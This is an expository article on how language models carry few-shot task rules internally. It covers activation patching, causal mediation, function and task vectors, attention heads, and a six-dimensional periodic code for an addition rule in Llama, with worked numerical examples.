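# Low-dimensional mediators of in-context learning in language models

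## Few-shot rules, activations and what it means to mediate

In in-context learning, a language model infers a task from examples in its prompt and performs it, with no change to the model's weights. Suppose a prompt contains the lines "sea → mer", "bread → pain" and "water → eau", and ends with "dog →". A capable model continues with *chien*, although nothing in the prompt mentions French or translation. Each solved pair is called an example, and the final word is the query.

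Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020), in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, introduced the term "in-context learning" together with GPT-3, an OpenAI model with 175 billion parameters. In what they called few-shot learning, they typically gave the model 10 to 100 examples of a task and then one unsolved case. They left open whether a model learns a new task from such a prompt or recognises one that it met in training. For translation into French, recognition is more likely, since web text contains a great deal of French. "Inferring the rule" may then mean selecting one of many rules the model already has.

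Illustrations of few-shot prompting often include an instruction that names the task. In *The Prompt Report* (2024), the translation prompt opens with "Translate English to French:" before it pairs sea otter with *loutre de mer*. Without the instruction, a model given the word "dog" must infer from the pairs that it should answer with a French translation. It must also produce the word *chien*, which the pairs don't supply.

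The same rule applies to every query, even though the answers differ. While processing the prompt, the model might therefore form an internal state that represents "answer in French" and works equally well for *cat* or *bridge*. *Function Vectors in Large Language Models* (Todd, Li and colleagues, 2023) reports states of this sort, extracted as single vectors. Discussing how small such a state can be, and how to test whether it causes the model to apply the rule, requires terms from neural networks and causal statistics.

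### Inside a transformer

A transformer, the design behind most current language models, cuts text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and predicts the next token from the ones before it. Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, present the computation as a series of additions. The model first looks up a vector, a list of numbers, for each token. In Llama-3-8B, an open model from Meta, the list has 4,096 entries. A stack of layers then revises the vectors. Each layer contains a set of attention heads and a feed-forward network, and each of these parts computes something from the current vectors and adds the result back in. At any position, therefore:

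h = the token's initial vector + the outputs of all attention heads so far + the outputs of all feed-forward networks so far

Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call this running sum the residual stream. The layers communicate through it, and it does no processing itself. *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (2026) makes the stronger claim that components have no other channel across layers and positions. If the three French pairs influence the answer, they do so through the residual stream, where an experimenter can look for that influence.

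Feed-forward networks work on each position separately, and only attention heads move information between positions. A head reads the residual stream at the current and earlier positions, weights what it reads, and writes the result at the current one. The initial vector at the final arrow represents only an arrow, so everything about *eau*, *mer* and even *dog* gets there through attention. No position can read from later ones, so only the last position has access to the entire prompt. *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) treats the last position as the natural place to look for that reason, and Todd and colleagues work there too.

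After the last layer, the unembedding matrix turns the final vector at the last position into a score for each possible next token, and another function converts the scores into probabilities. Multiplying a sum by a matrix gives the sum of the separate products, so (leaving aside a rescaling step) one can split the score for *chien* into one contribution per component. These contributions include what a head adds to the score directly, but not its effect through later layers that read its output. A head that passes "French" to a later layer, which then retrieves *chien*, might make only a small direct contribution. To find such a head, researchers have to change its output and observe the effect.

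### Directions, subspaces and the projector

We have little reason to expect any one of the 4,096 numbers to stand for French. Elhage and colleagues point out that the model would behave exactly as before if one rotated the whole space and adjusted every matrix that reads from it or writes to it. Researchers therefore look for directions, which combine many coordinates in fixed proportions. A subspace is the set of all vectors that one can build from a few chosen directions. Its dimension is the smallest number of directions needed to build it, and its complement is the set of all vectors at right angles to it. The architecture gives some reason to think that small subspaces matter, because a single head often works with only 64 or 128 dimensions, so different heads can use the stream for separate messages without interfering.

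The projector P is the matrix that keeps the part of a vector inside a subspace and discards the rest. Two dimensions are enough to see it work. Take the direction u = (0.6, 0.8), which has length 1, and the state h = (2, 11). The amount of h along u is 0.6 × 2 + 0.8 × 11 = 10, so the part inside the subspace is ten steps along u:

Ph = 10 × (0.6, 0.8) = (6, 8)

The remainder is (2, 11) − (6, 8) = (−4, 3), which is perpendicular to u because 0.6 × (−4) + 0.8 × 3 = 0. For several directions, we choose mutually perpendicular vectors of length 1, make them the columns of a matrix U, and compute P = UUᵀ. The matrix I − P then projects onto the complement, where I is the identity matrix, which leaves every vector unchanged.

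### Mediation

Splitting a vector into parts does not show which part matters, so researchers use causal mediation analysis, a method from statistics. *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP* (Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues, 2020) explains the method with the example of a drug that gives patients headaches. The patients take aspirin for the headaches, and the aspirin also affects their health. Some of the drug's effect on health therefore comes through the aspirin, which is the mediator, and some does not.

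For a language model, the treatment is a change of prompt and the mediator is an internal state through which the change produces some or all of its effect on the output. Call a prompt with proper French pairs clean, and one whose pairs no longer follow the rule corrupted. Let Y be the outcome, such as the probability of *chien*. Then:

total effect = Y(clean prompt) − Y(corrupted prompt)

indirect effect = Y(corrupted prompt, mediator set to its clean value) − Y(corrupted prompt)

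These follow the computer scientist Judea Pearl's definitions, which *Direct and Indirect Effects* (2019) gives in general form as averages over many cases.

Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues (2024) note in their survey of the field, *The Quest for the Right Mediator*, that a total effect does not by itself show which components are responsible. In an example from Vig and colleagues, the model gave *he* a probability of 3.1% and *she* 22.4% after "The nurse said that", a *he*-to-*she* ratio of about 0.14. Replacing *nurse* with *man* raised the ratio to about 13.1. This shows that the model is sensitive to the word, but not where in the network that sensitivity lies. To find out, Vig and colleagues kept the original sentence and set chosen neurons to the values that *man* would have produced. In a related test on pronouns, they did the same with attention heads. In the small version of GPT-2,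 setting 10 of the 144 heads had as much effect as setting all of them.

A compact mediator for a translation rule would be the same kind of result, with a subspace in place of the ten heads. A researcher can test 144 heads one by one, but a 4,096-dimensional space contains infinitely many directions, so they have to fit the subspace to data or construct it by hand. Mueller and colleagues warn that either method introduces confounds.

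### Patching

Activation patching is the usual way to set a mediator to a chosen value. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) describes the procedure. For the French prompt, the experimenter starts with a clean run and saves the model's activations. A corrupted run with the same query gives the baseline. In the patched run, the experimenter runs the model on the corrupted prompt again but replaces one activation with its saved clean value, and the later layers compute from there.

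How the two prompts differ determines what a patch can detect. In Heimersheim and Nanda's example, a model completes "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome". Patching between this prompt and "The Louvre is in" locates the part of the model that handles the landmark, while patching between it and an Italian version of the same sentence locates the part that handles the language.

For few-shot rules, a common corruption shuffles the answers among the examples, so that bread goes with *eau* and water with *mer*. *In-Context Learning Operates as Concept Subspace Learning* (Tang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) uses corruptions of this type because they preserve the prompt's format, length and token statistics. But the shuffled answers are still all in French, so the prompt reveals the output language even when every pair is wrong. Baselines from Todd and colleagues suggest how much task information can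 survive shuffling. On six tasks, including English to French, GPT-J answered 39.1% of queries correctly after shuffled examples and 5.5% after no examples, counting only queries it gets right after ten correctly paired examples. A patch into a shuffled prompt therefore measures what correct pairing adds, which may be much less than the whole rule.

Whole-state patching copies the entire activation at one place, so that h_clean replaces h_corr. Subspace patching copies only the part that lies in a chosen subspace:

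h_patched = h_corr + P(h_clean − h_corr)

Let h_clean be the earlier state (2, 11) and let h_corr be (7, 1). The difference is (−5, 10), its amount along u is 0.6 × (−5) + 0.8 × 10 = 5, and its projection is (3, 4). The patched state is (7, 1) + (3, 4) = (10, 5). Its amount along u is 10, the same as the clean state's, and its part at right angles to u is (4, −3), the same as the corrupted state's. Replacing P with I − P copies the complement instead and gives (−1, 7). For a single direction, the formula matches the one that Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) use in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, their critique of the method. Neither run produced the state (10, 5), and a patch can put a model into a state that its own processing would not reach.

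Tang and colleagues score a patch by its recovery rate, the share of the lost accuracy that it restores:

recovery rate = 100 × (patched accuracy − corrupted accuracy) / (clean accuracy − corrupted accuracy)

Suppose a model answers 80% of queries correctly after clean prompts, 30% after corrupted prompts and 65% after a patch to the subspace. The recovery rate is 100 × (65 − 30) / (80 − 30) = 70%. This does not mean the subspace holds 70% of the information about the rule. The rate also becomes unstable when the gap between clean and corrupted accuracy is small. If the gap were five points, one more correct answer per hundred queries after the patch would raise the rate by 20 points. The rates for a subspace and its complement also need not add up to 100%, because later layers can respond to the two parts in combination. In their experiments, however, Vig and colleagues found that direct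 and indirect effects nearly added up to the total effect, which they called surprising for a nonlinear model.

The choice of layer also matters. Copying the whole last-position state after the final layer gives 100% recovery by construction, because that state is the unembedding's only input. By then the clean state already favours *chien*, so a successful patch may have transferred the answer along with the rule, or instead of it.

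### Correlation, sufficiency and necessity

Being able to read the rule from an activation is the weakest evidence that the activation is a mediator. A researcher might train a probe, a classifier that tells French prompts from Spanish ones by their activations. Even if the probe is perfectly accurate, the model may not use what it detects. Makelov and colleagues describe the extreme case, in which activations differ between two prompts along a direction that doesn't affect any later component, so patching along it doesn't change the output.

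*Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) places probes at association, the lowest level of Pearl's causal ladder. The next level is intervention, and the highest is counterfactuals, which concern what would have happened in a particular case. The paper also compares 186 claims from 50 interpretability papers with the methods behind them, and finds that roughly half of the claims could be read more strongly than the evidence supported.

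Patching a state from the clean run into the corrupted run tests whether that state is sufficient to restore the behaviour. Any sufficiency depends on the query and the rest of the model. Inserting "answer in French" can produce *chien* only because the query in the corrupted run is still *dog* and the later layers still have their French vocabulary.

To test necessity, researchers patch in the opposite direction, from the corrupted run into the clean one, and see whether removing the state destroys the behaviour. Heimersheim and Nanda use logic gates to show that sufficiency and necessity don't imply each other. If two heads both carry the rule and either is enough, restoring one brings back the French answers, but removing one has no effect. If the model needs both heads, removing either breaks the behaviour, and restoring only one doesn't bring it back. Real networks contain both arrangements.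 Some have backup heads that compensate when another head fails, and in one measurement that Heimersheim and Nanda cite, the backup made up about 70% of the loss. A necessity test can therefore understate how much a component normally contributes.

Joshi and colleagues use the word "necessary" more strictly. For them, necessity concerns a specific input, and establishing it requires a model of what stays fixed when the state changes, which an average over patched prompts does not provide. They still recommend patching in both directions as a practical step, and that seems the right working standard. If inserting a subspace restores the behaviour and removing it destroys the behaviour, that is much stronger evidence that the model itself uses the subspace to carry the rule than a successful insertion alone.

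The question about French has two parts. The first is whether there is a compact mediator, a subspace with a few dozen of the 4,096 dimensions whose clean value is enough to restore most of the behaviour when other subspaces of that size are not. The second is what its existence would imply about the computation. Tang and colleagues report a compact mediator for the tasks they studied, but add that the full set of components behind the behaviour need not be low-dimensional. For example, a head might need only a few numbers to pass on "French" while the layers that turn *dog* into *chien* use thousands.

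## Vectors that carry a task from one prompt to another

In 2023, two research groups independently found that a vector taken from a prompt demonstrating a task can make a language model perform that task in another prompt. Hendel, Geva and Globerson (2023), in *In-Context Learning Creates Task Vectors*, copied the whole activation at one position and called it a task vector. Todd and colleagues built a function vector from the outputs of a few attention heads.

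Hendel and colleagues started from a guess about how the model divides the work. Write S for the examples and x for the query. A transformer could combine the two in any way at all, for instance by finding the example most similar to the query and adapting its answer. They proposed something much simpler:

output = f(x; θ), where θ = A(S)

A compresses the examples into a vector θ without using the query, and f applies the rule to the query without using the examples directly. They looked for θ in the state at the final arrow after L layers.

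An ordinary run can't test this, because by layer L the state at the arrow already depends on the query, and the later layers can still attend to the examples. Hendel and colleagues therefore used two runs. In the first, the model processes the examples followed by a dummy query, such as *plum*, and they save the state at the arrow after layer L. In the second, the model gets only the real query and an arrow, and they replace the arrow's state at layer L with the saved one. For the French prompt, the second run would contain only "dog →". If the model then produces *chien*, the rule must have come from the saved state, which can't have supplied the answer itself because *dog* was not in the first prompt.

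They tried this on 18 tasks with one-token answers, in seven models of 2.8 to 30 billion parameters, after choosing L on separate data. The patched runs kept about 80–90% of the accuracy the models reached with examples, while accuracy with neither examples nor a patch was 10–20%. *Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* (2025) uses this comparison to define a task vector as formed if inserting it brings accuracy close to the few-shot level and above the level without examples.

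By that standard, some models form a vector for English-to-French translation much more clearly than others. The averages hide much of this variation between models, and also between translation directions. LLaMA 7B translated 78% of words correctly with the patch and 88% with examples, while Pythia 2.8B translated 28% and 60%. Pythia kept more of its accuracy from French into English (64% with the patch, 82% with examples), so its difficulty may be producing French when the prompt contains none.

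The vectors were stable across prompts for the same task. In LLaMA 7B, Hendel and colleagues made 50 vectors per task from different examples and dummy queries. Vectors for the same task lay closer together than vectors for different tasks.

### Building a function vector

Todd and colleagues began with a similar test. They averaged the last-position state over many antonym prompts and added the average at layer 12 of GPT-J when the prompt was a single word with no examples. The model then gave the correct antonym 24.3% of the time. But an average of whole states includes everything the prompts have in common, and they wanted a vector with a stronger effect, so they searched the attention heads, the only parts of the model that move information between positions.

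First, they ran the model on 100 clean prompts for a task, each with ten examples, and averaged each head's output at the last position. The queries differ from prompt to prompt, so averaging mostly removes *dog* and *cat* and keeps what the prompts share. They then ran the model on prompts with shuffled answers, set one head at a time to its clean average, and measured the head's causal indirect effect:

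indirect effect = P(correct answer | shuffled prompt, head set to its clean average) − P(correct answer | shuffled prompt)

Suppose the model gives *chien* a probability of 0.20 when the example pairs are shuffled, and 0.24 when one head's output is then replaced with its average over clean prompts. That head's effect is 0.04. This is the indirect effect of mediation analysis, except that the mediator's clean value is averaged over prompts instead of taken from one matching prompt.

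For GPT-J, they averaged these effects over 25 shuffled prompts for each of 18 tasks and ranked all 448 heads. Even the strongest head raised the probability of the correct answer by only about five percentage points, so no single head carries the rule. They kept the top ten because adding more helped little for most tasks. They kept more in larger models, such as 20 of 1,024 heads in the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 and 100 of 5,120 in the 70-billion-parameter version.

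The function vector v is the sum of the selected heads' clean averages for a task. Because the ranking averages over tasks, the same ten heads serve for all of them, and only their outputs change from French to antonyms. To use the vector, Todd and colleagues add it to the residual stream at the last position, about a third of the way through the network (layer 9 of 28 in GPT-J):

h_new = h + v

The addition leaves the query's information in place, whereas Hendel and colleagues' patch overwrites the state at the arrow. The ten heads are in different layers, so adding all their outputs at layer 9 assumes that nearby layers use the residual stream in much the same way. Some evidence supports this assumption, but the model never receives these outputs together at layer 9 in normal use.

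The edit for any one task is a shift along a single direction in a 4,096-dimensional space, but this does not show that the rules for many tasks share a small subspace. Each GPT-J head can write into 256 dimensions, so ten heads could together reach as many as 2,560, and forty tasks could have forty vectors pointing in unrelated directions. It is also unclear how the heads extract the rule from separate examples. *Understanding Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* (2025) still calls the mechanism behind such vectors "poorly understood", although it reports that they also form in small transformers trained from scratch on synthetic data.

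### What the vector does in new prompts

Todd and colleagues report their main results as averages over six tasks: antonyms, capitalisation, capitals of countries, English-to-French translation, past tenses and plurals. They added each vector to prompts with shuffled examples and to zero-shot prompts, which contain the query and no examples.

| Model | Shuffled examples | Shuffled + vector | Zero-shot | Zero-shot + vector |
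|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J (6 billion parameters) | 39.1% | 90.8% | 5.5% | 57.5% |
| GPT-NeoX (20 billion) | 32.5% | 90.7% | 6.7% | 57.1% |
| Llama 2 (70 billion) | 52.3% | 96.5% | 8.2% | 83.8% |

These percentages cover only the queries that a model answers correctly after ten proper examples, so clean accuracy is 100% by construction. They measure how much of an existing ability the vector reproduces, rather than how well the model does the task. The recovery rate for GPT-J is about 85% with shuffled examples and 55% in zero-shot prompts. For the largest Llama 2, it is 93% and 82%. Todd and colleagues also tested GPT-J without this filter, which could make the method look better than it is, and the vectors' effects hardly changed.

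With the same vectors, GPT-J scores 33 points higher when the prompt contains ten wrongly paired examples than when it contains none. The vector therefore seems to lack some of the information that even wrong pairs reveal, such as the output language, or to carry it too weakly to work alone. The plain average of whole states depends on the prompt even more, bringing GPT-J to 79.5% with shuffled examples but only 9.5% with none.

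Results also vary widely by task. In one set of zero-shot tests on GPT-J, the vector for capitals gave 83.2% accuracy, the French one 44.7% and the past-tense one 19.7%. The vectors for a few other tasks, including synonyms and naming an athlete's sport, had little effect. Across 34 further tasks, zero-shot accuracy averaged 46.1% for GPT-J and 74.2% for the largest Llama 2 model.

A vector can still work in prompts laid out differently from the ones it came from, which all used "Q:" and "A:". When Todd and colleagues tried 20 other layouts, adding the vectors raised GPT-J's zero-shot accuracy from 6.2% to 40.0%, though results varied widely between layouts. They then tested the vectors in ordinary sentences. GPT-J normally continues *The word "sky", means* with a definition. With the French vector, the correct translation appeared within five tokens for 51.2% of words, compared with 0.0%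 without it. After "When I think of x, I usually", the French vector worked for only 19.0% of words, although the antonym vector worked for 61.1%.

In some of these completions, the model continued in French after translating the word. Todd and colleagues conclude that the vector captured more than the word-for-word task it came from, which is consistent with a general "answer in French" state. But they added the vector again at every token the model generated, which may account for some of the extra French.

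They also tested whether vectors for simple tasks add up to vectors for harder ones. Take a list of countries, and suppose the task is to name the capital of the last one. A vector for it might be:

v(capital of last) = v(copy last) + v(capital of first) − v(copy first)

In GPT-J, this sum reached 60% accuracy, compared with 15% for the vector extracted directly from prompts for the combined task and 32% for ten ordinary examples. The same method reached only 6% for translating the last item into French. In the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2, the composed vector for capitals reached 37%, compared with 73% for the direct one. Some tasks in some models seem to split into a part that selects a word and a part that transforms it, but adding vectors does not work reliably.

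Todd and colleagues describe the vector as a trigger for a procedure the model already has, and they use antonyms to argue that it does not perform the task itself. If adding a fixed vector v were enough to turn words into their opposites, then big + v = small and small + v = big, so 2v = 0 and v would have to be zero. The antonym vector is not zero and works in both directions, so other parts of the network must be doing the conversion. The vector's loss of effect in late layers also fits their description.

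### Testing whether the model relies on it

A successful insertion shows that one vector is enough to trigger a task, but the model might still use other mechanisms when real examples are present. Hendel and colleagues tested this by inserting a task vector from one task into a prompt with examples of another. When the examples showed past tenses and the vector was for gerunds (*go* → *going*), the model gave the correct gerund 95% of the time. For two other pairs of tasks, it gave the answer matching the inserted vector 77% and 78% of the time. The inserted vector mostly determined the output, even though the later layers could still attend to the examples.

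Hendel and colleagues infer that the model relies mainly on the task vector. That is a fair inference for the layers after L, but the patch replaced the entire state at that position, which consists of thousands of numbers. The experiment therefore doesn't show where in the state the rule is encoded, or whether the model would fail if a smaller part of the state were missing.

Removing components is a more direct test of necessity. In *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, Yin and Steinhardt (2025) ran this test on FV heads, whose outputs make up the function vector, and on induction heads. If a text contains "A B" and later "A" again, an induction head attends to the B that followed the first A, which makes B a more likely continuation. Earlier work had treated this copying as the main mechanism of in-context learning, but it is not obvious how copying would produce *chien*,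 a word that the prompt doesn't contain.

Function-vector (FV) heads and induction heads are hard to separate. Todd and colleagues found that three of their ten FV heads in GPT-J also behave like induction heads. Yin and Steinhardt compared the top 2% of each kind in 12 models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters. The two sets had no heads in common in seven models and overlapped by 5–15% in the others. But a typical FV head ranked around the 90th to 95th percentile for induction, and a typical induction head ranked about as high on the FV measure. Removing the strongest induction heads may therefore also remove part of the FV mechanism.

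To control for this, they removed induction heads while keeping the top FV heads, and then removed FV heads while keeping the top induction heads. They removed a head by fixing its output at its average over the whole set of tasks, so that the output no longer varied with the task. They then measured accuracy on 19 tasks they had not used to choose the FV heads. In models with more than a billion parameters, removing induction heads reduced accuracy about as little as removing random heads. Removing FV heads still reduced it substantially, and the difference between the effects of removing FV heads and induction heads grew with model size. In the smallest model, the two effects were about the same.

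Yin and Steinhardt attribute much of the disagreement with earlier work to a difference in measures. The earlier studies measured how much better a model predicts the 500th token of a text than the 50th, as a sign that it uses context. On that measure, induction heads mattered more than FV heads in models above 345 million parameters. Both sides therefore had evidence, but for different abilities, and only few-shot accuracy concerns the rule a model infers from examples.

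The two mechanisms seem to be linked during the training of the Pythia models. Induction heads appeared around step 1,000 of 143,000, and FV heads around step 16,000. Many FV heads began with high induction scores that later fell, while no head changed from an FV head to an induction head. Yin and Steinhardt suspect that induction helps models learn the function-vector mechanism. They also consider that these heads may do both jobs, but removing FV heads with low induction scores still hurts performance, which fits poorly with that explanation.

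Unlike insertion, these ablations provide evidence of necessity, but only for the heads, not for the vector. Disabling a head removes everything that distinguishes its output from the average, including details specific to the query or prompt that Todd and colleagues average out when they build the vector. The model could therefore need the heads partly for information that the vector lacks.

### Instructions and examples

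If the French vector represents the rule, it should be the same whether the model is given word pairs or the instruction "Translate English to French". Davidson, Gureckis and colleagues (2025), in *Do different prompting methods yield a common task representation in language models?*, adapted Todd and colleagues' procedure to test this. They used a large Llama model to write instructions for about 50 sets of task data and kept the five that worked best for each task. An instruction has no answers to shuffle, so they used three kinds of uninformative text as the corrupted prompt: strings of tokens sampled from the model, passages of ordinary prose, and instructions for other tasks.

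In the best models, instruction-derived vectors raised zero-shot accuracy from below 20% to above 50%. However, the vectors for the two types of prompt came mostly from different heads. Of the top 20 heads for each type, seven were the same in Llama-3.2-3B and four in Llama-3.1-8B. This overlap is still far greater than chance, since two random sets of 20 from the larger model's 1,024 heads would share less than one head on average. Individual instruction heads also had weaker effects, which suggests that the model spreads this information over more of them.

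Adding the instruction and example vectors together usually worked better than adding either alone, which suggests that they carry different information. But adding the same vector twice sometimes worked just as well, which weakens that argument. Davidson and colleagues found clearer evidence by exchanging heads. They built vectors from the outputs on examples of heads they had found with instructions, and from the outputs on instructions of heads they had found with examples. Accuracy fell in both cases, but usually fell less in the first. Instruction heads seem to play a minor part in learning from examples, while the main heads for examples seem less useful for instructions.

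The instruction vectors were more effective in models that had been further trained to follow instructions. Some vectors from these models worked almost as well when Davidson and colleagues inserted them into the original models, which lacked that training. The original models can apparently respond to such a vector better than they can form one from an instruction.

A function vector extracted from examples is therefore not a universal representation of its task. Davidson and colleagues do not rule out a common representation elsewhere, and the outputs of the shared heads became more alike in later layers, so the processing of examples and instructions might converge. Still, the subspace that carries "answer in French" after three word pairs may differ from the one that carries it after an instruction.

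### Choosing heads without a causal search

Todd and colleagues' search is expensive, because it needs a separate patched run for every head on every corrupted prompt. Adler, Byers and Crovella (2026), in *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation*, select heads from ordinary runs instead. Their prompts end in a colon, as in "hot: cold, good:". For each head, they estimate its average output at a colon in general text, the "mean field", and subtract that from its average output on the task:

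r = average output on task prompts − output expected at a colon in general text

They keep the ten heads with the longest difference vectors r and add those vectors to make the function vector. Once the averages for general text are available, this method takes one run per prompt and no corrupted prompts. The subtraction is essential because some heads produce large outputs whatever the task. When they ranked Gemma-2-2B's heads by the size of their raw output instead, accuracy on capitals dropped to zero.

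In GPT-J, the shortcut works about as well as the search. It picked seven of Todd and colleagues' ten heads for antonyms, five for capitals and four for past tenses, and the two methods' accuracies were statistically indistinguishable on all three tasks. Random sets of ten heads scored 0–1%, so the choice of heads does matter.

Gemma-2-2B, a smaller model from Google, gave a different picture. The next table compares the two complete methods on zero-shot prompts.

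| Task | Heads in common (of 10) | Causal search | Mean-field selection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Antonyms | 2 | 57% | 76% |
| Capitals | 2–3 | 91% | 1% |
| Past tenses | 3 | 47% | 93% |
| Languages of countries | 2 | 27% | 37% |
| Currencies | 2–3 | 7% | 0% |
| English to French | 2 | 0% | 26% |

The two methods aren't interchangeable in this model, because on capitals one succeeds and the other fails completely. Adler and colleagues call them comparable, and the averages over these six tasks are almost equal, at 38% and 39%. A low score also doesn't prove that the heads lack the rule. The mean-field heads reached 71% on French when Adler and colleagues added each head's vector at that head's own layer, instead of adding one sum at a single layer.

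The antonym results matter most for the search for a mediator because they show that finding a vector that triggers a task does not identify a unique place where the model keeps the rule. The causal search chose heads mainly in layers 12 to 15, and the mean-field method chose heads mainly in layers 6 to 9. The two sets shared only two heads, but both produced vectors that trigger the task in most cases. The earlier heads may pass the rule to the later ones, or the model may carry it along more than one route.

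## How attention heads build the rule from examples

A function vector is an average over many prompts, so it can't show how a model turns the separate pairs in one prompt into a single rule. *Understanding In-context Learning of Addition via Activation Subspaces* (Hu, Yin and colleagues, 2025) studies that step using arithmetic instead of translation. Each prompt contains five examples, such as "5→12" and "31→38", followed by a query such as "20→". The rule is to add a constant k, which is 7 here, so the answer is 27. Inputs range from 1 to 100 and k from 1 to 30. Llama-3-8B-instruct, the model the paper examines most closely, answers 87% of these prompts correctly.

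Arithmetic tasks show more clearly than word tasks what the model inferred from the examples. With a query such as *Japan*, some tasks, such as naming a capital, are more likely than others before the model has seen any example. The number 20 gives no clue to k, so a model that reliably answers 27 must have inferred k = 7 from the examples. All thirty rules also share the same inputs and layout, so any consistent difference between their activations is related to k.

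### From 1,024 heads to three

Like Todd and colleagues, Hu and colleagues averaged each head's output at the last position over 100 prompts for each rule. But Todd and colleagues had ranked heads by testing them one at a time, which can miss heads that work only in combination. Hu and colleagues searched for a good combination directly. They gave each of the model's 1,024 heads a coefficient c between 0 and 1 and built a vector for each k:

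v(k) = c₁a₁(k) + c₂a₂(k) + … + c₁₀₂₄a₁₀₂₄(k)

Here a₁(k) is the first head's average output for the rule "add k". They added v(k) to the residual stream of a prompt with no examples, a third of the way through the network, and adjusted the coefficients to minimise

loss = error in predicting x + k, plus 0.05 × (c₁ + c₂ + … + c₁₀₂₄)

The second term penalizes the use of each head, so the search drove most coefficients toward zero. It left 33 heads with coefficients above 0.2 and all others below 0.01. On five values of k not used in the search, the weighted sum gave 87% accuracy, compared with 92% for real examples.

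A plain sum of the 33 heads' outputs reached 85% across all thirty rules. The top 33 heads in Todd and colleagues' ranking reached only 31%, although the two sets shared 13 heads.

Some of the 33 heads might only make the model answer with a number. To find the ones that carry k, Hu and colleagues replaced a head's output for a particular k with its average over all thirty values of k, which keeps the general signal but erases k. When they did this to all but three heads, accuracy was still 79%. With only the strongest head left intact, accuracy was 21%, but it rose to 85% when they multiplied that head's output by six. That head alone seems to encode k well enough, but too weakly. Apart from the chosen three, no head they tested this way exceeded 19% accuracy at any multiplier.

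They also tested whether the model needs these three heads by erasing k from them while it processed real examples. Accuracy fell from 87% to 43%, whereas erasing k from random sets of three among the other 30 heads made almost no difference. The three heads clearly matter in normal use. But some information about k still gets through, perhaps by way of backup heads, since a model guessing k would be right only about once in thirty tries.

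### Six numbers for one rule

Each of these heads writes into 128 dimensions. Hu and colleagues had thirty average vectors per head, one for each k, which can vary in at most 29 dimensions around their mean. Principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which a set of vectors varies most, showed that six directions account for 97% of the variation. Keeping only those six directions in each head reduced accuracy from 79% to 76%.

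The coordinates along these directions rise and fall in a partly regular pattern as k increases. Hu and colleagues recombined the coordinates and found that the results fit six waves, with periods 2, 5, 10, 10, 25 and 50. The waves with periods 2, 5 and 10 repeat every ten steps, so they can encode only the last digit of k. The two slower waves, with periods 25 and 50, indicate its rough size.

Take k = 17, and let each coordinate be a plain cosine, cos(2πk/period), with a sine for the second wave of period 10. (The model's own waves have other phases.) At period 5, 17 steps make 3.4 turns, which leaves the wave 0.4 of a turn, or 144°, into its cycle. The cosine of 144° is −0.81. The other values follow in the same way:

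| k | Period 2 | Period 5 | Period 10, cosine | Period 10, sine | Period 25 | Period 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | −1.00 | −0.81 | −0.31 | −0.95 | −0.19 | 0.64 |
| 17 | −1.00 | −0.81 | −0.31 | −0.95 | −0.43 | −0.54 |
| 27 | −1.00 | −0.81 | −0.31 | −0.95 | 0.88 | −0.97 |

The first four columns identify the numbers that end in 7, and the last two distinguish 7, 17 and 27 from one another. The two waves of period 10 would be enough to identify the last digit, because they place the ten digits around a circle, but neighbouring digits are close together on it. The wave of period 2 moves neighbours further apart. For example, it is −1 for 7 and +1 for 8.

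Interventions support this reading. When Hu and colleagues kept only the four last-digit dimensions of the strongest head, the model usually got the last digit right even if the whole answer was wrong. When they removed those four dimensions, wrong last digits accounted for nearly all the errors. Removing the period-2 direction alone did little. Hu and colleagues suggest this is because parity is easy to guess, but the direction may also be redundant, since the period-10 waves already determine whether k is odd.

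Two smaller Llama models use the same periods. In Qwen-2.5-7B, only one of the three main heads shows the waves, and the other two change abruptly between 10 and 11 and between 20 and 21. Hu and colleagues think this is because Qwen's tokenizer splits numbers into digits, while Llama's has a single token for each number below 100. Together, the three Qwen heads reach only 29% accuracy, compared with 91% for real examples, so the reduction to three heads has so far been shown only in Llama models.

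*Latent Concept Disentanglement in Transformer-based Language Models* (2025) reports a much simpler code for the same kind of task. The researchers trained a two-layer transformer from scratch on addition alone, with offsets of 1, 4, 7 and so on. The task vectors lay almost exactly on a straight line in order of offset, with more than 99.9% of their variation along one direction. A mixture of the vectors for the smallest and largest offsets usually made the model add the offset in between. This wouldn't work with a periodic code, because the midpoint between the vectors for 7 and 9 has a period-2 coordinate of −1, while the vector for 8 has +1.

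A rule can therefore take up one dimension in one model and six per head in another. Even when the rule depends on a single hidden number, the vectors for different values can lie along a curve instead of a straight line. The same researchers trained small models to continue a path around a circle whose radius the model had to infer. The vectors for different radii lay in order along a smooth curve, and two directions captured 94–97% of their variation. Mixing the vectors for the smallest and largest radius again steered the model towards a radius in between.

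These codes work because the rules form a family with a numerical parameter, which gives them an order that rules like "answer in French" and "answer in Spanish" don't have. The addition results also show only how many dimensions are needed to tell thirty versions of one rule apart. They don't show how many would be needed to separate different tasks, such as translation and finding antonyms.

### Tracing the number back to the examples

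A head's output at the last position is a weighted sum over the tokens before it:

head output = α₁Mz₁ + α₂Mz₂ + … + αₙMzₙ

Here zₜ is the residual stream at token t, αₜ is the attention that the last position gives to that token, and M is a fixed matrix belonging to the head. Let P be the projector onto the head's six-dimensional subspace. Applying it to both sides gives

P(head output) = α₁PMz₁ + α₂PMz₂ + … + αₙPMzₙ

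This splits the signal for k exactly into one contribution per token. The matrix PM has a rank of at most six, so its output depends on at most six directions in the residual stream at each earlier token. Hu and colleagues can therefore start from the subspace where the head collects the rule (they call this aggregation) and work back to the subspace it reads from at each example (extraction). The identity holds for any head and any subspace, so where the signal comes from has to be measured.

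The signal that the three heads extract about k, the number added, comes mostly from the answers in the examples, such as the 12 in "5→12". The heads' attention and the strength of the signal both peak at these answers. To see what the signal contains, Hu and colleagues used prompts whose examples had different values of k, such as "5→12" followed by "31→34". The signal from each answer best matched the head's vector for that example's difference, which would be 7 and 3 here. Earlier layers must therefore have already compared 12 with 5, and the three heads collect the results.

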